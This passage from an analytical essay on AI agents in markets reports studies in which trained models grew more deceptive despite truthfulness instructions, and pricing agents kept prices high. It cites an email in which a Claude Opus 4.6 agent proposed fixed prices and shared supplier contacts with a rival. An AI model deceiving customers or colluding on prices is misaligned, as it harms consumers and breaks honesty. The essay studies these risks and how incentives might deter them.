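These are relative changes, so their importance depends on the starting level. If 10 in 100 sales pitches were deceptive before, a 14% rise brings the number to only 11.4, but on social media, disinformation nearly tripled. The gains in success were small by comparison, which suggests a designer could avoid much of the harm by giving up a little success, as with the first tonnes of emissions in the battery examples.

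The models became more deceptive even when El and Zou told them to stay truthful, but the pricing agents in *Position* obeyed an instruction to avoid collusion. A likely reason is that El and Zou's models kept learning from their successes, which could reward replies that bent the instruction. The pricing agents got their instruction in a prompt, without that training. Avoiding collusion may also be easier than avoiding every misleading phrase.

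Other experiments have a model run a whole business. In Backlund and Petersson's Vending-Bench (2025), a model manages a simulated vending-machine company over a long period, and in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, several such companies compete. *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a paper on aligning agents in marketplaces, cites both. Competing agents that can write to each other don't need years of price signals to learn to collude. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studies messages between rival vending businesses. In one email, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent told a Gemini 3 Pro rival that several operators had been discussing their prices. It proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and offered to share supplier contacts. The email shows that a current model can explicitly propose a cartel, though one example doesn't show how often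 this happens.

The study's method of detecting lies would also work in training. A language model first lists the checkable claims in a message, such as statements about stock or past prices, and a program then compares them with the simulation's records. Cash balances needed special treatment because they change during the day, so comparing claims about them with a single logged value would have marked many honest statements as false. The researchers repeated the procedure with judges from two other model families, which guards against errors specific to one judge.

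### When honesty pays

Economists have a standard reply to such results. In a real market, a cheat may lose customers, pay fines and find that nobody wants to deal with it again, so an agent that maximises long-run profit should learn to be honest. Suppose a deception brings in a gain of G, and the chance of discovery is q. Discovery costs a fine F and future profits worth L. Cheating then pays only if

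G > q(F + L)

If a false claim earns an agent €2 and one in five is detected, the fine and the lost business together have to exceed €10 per detected claim to make false claims unprofitable. The lost business may well be worth that much if the customer is a regular, but not if the customer is a tourist who will never return.

The agreements between simulated countries support part of this reply. The medium penalty was enough to make learning agents keep their promises. But the simulation detected every breach. If an inspector finds only one breach in five, the penalty has to be five times as high to have the same effect.

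*Moloch's Bargain* may not test the reply, although it looks like evidence against it. If the simulated customers judge a pitch and never find out whether it was true, L and F are both zero, and deception maximizes the reward. A fairer experiment would let customers use the product, warn others and stop buying. A company that trains a sales agent on completed sales has the same problem. The law and the company's reputation influence the agent only if the reward includes refunds, complaints, fines and repeat purchases.

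The agent also has to give enough weight to future profit. If a lie costs €1 of profit in every later month, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 a month values the total loss at €9, while one with a factor of 0.5 values it at €1. The second agent would tell the lie for a gain of €2 even if it were certain to be found out.

Repeated dealing protects an agent's customers, but repeated competition between the same rivals harms them. The pricing agents kept prices high because they would compete again, and an agent that gives more weight to future profit has more to lose from a price war. The law covers only some of this behaviour. In most countries, an email that proposes fixed prices is evidence of an illegal agreement, but two agents that learn to follow each other's prices may leave nothing that a court would recognise as an agreement.

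Reputation is an even weaker check on pollution. Most of the people harmed by a tonne of CO2 aren't the polluter's customers, and many aren't born yet, so they can't take their business elsewhere.
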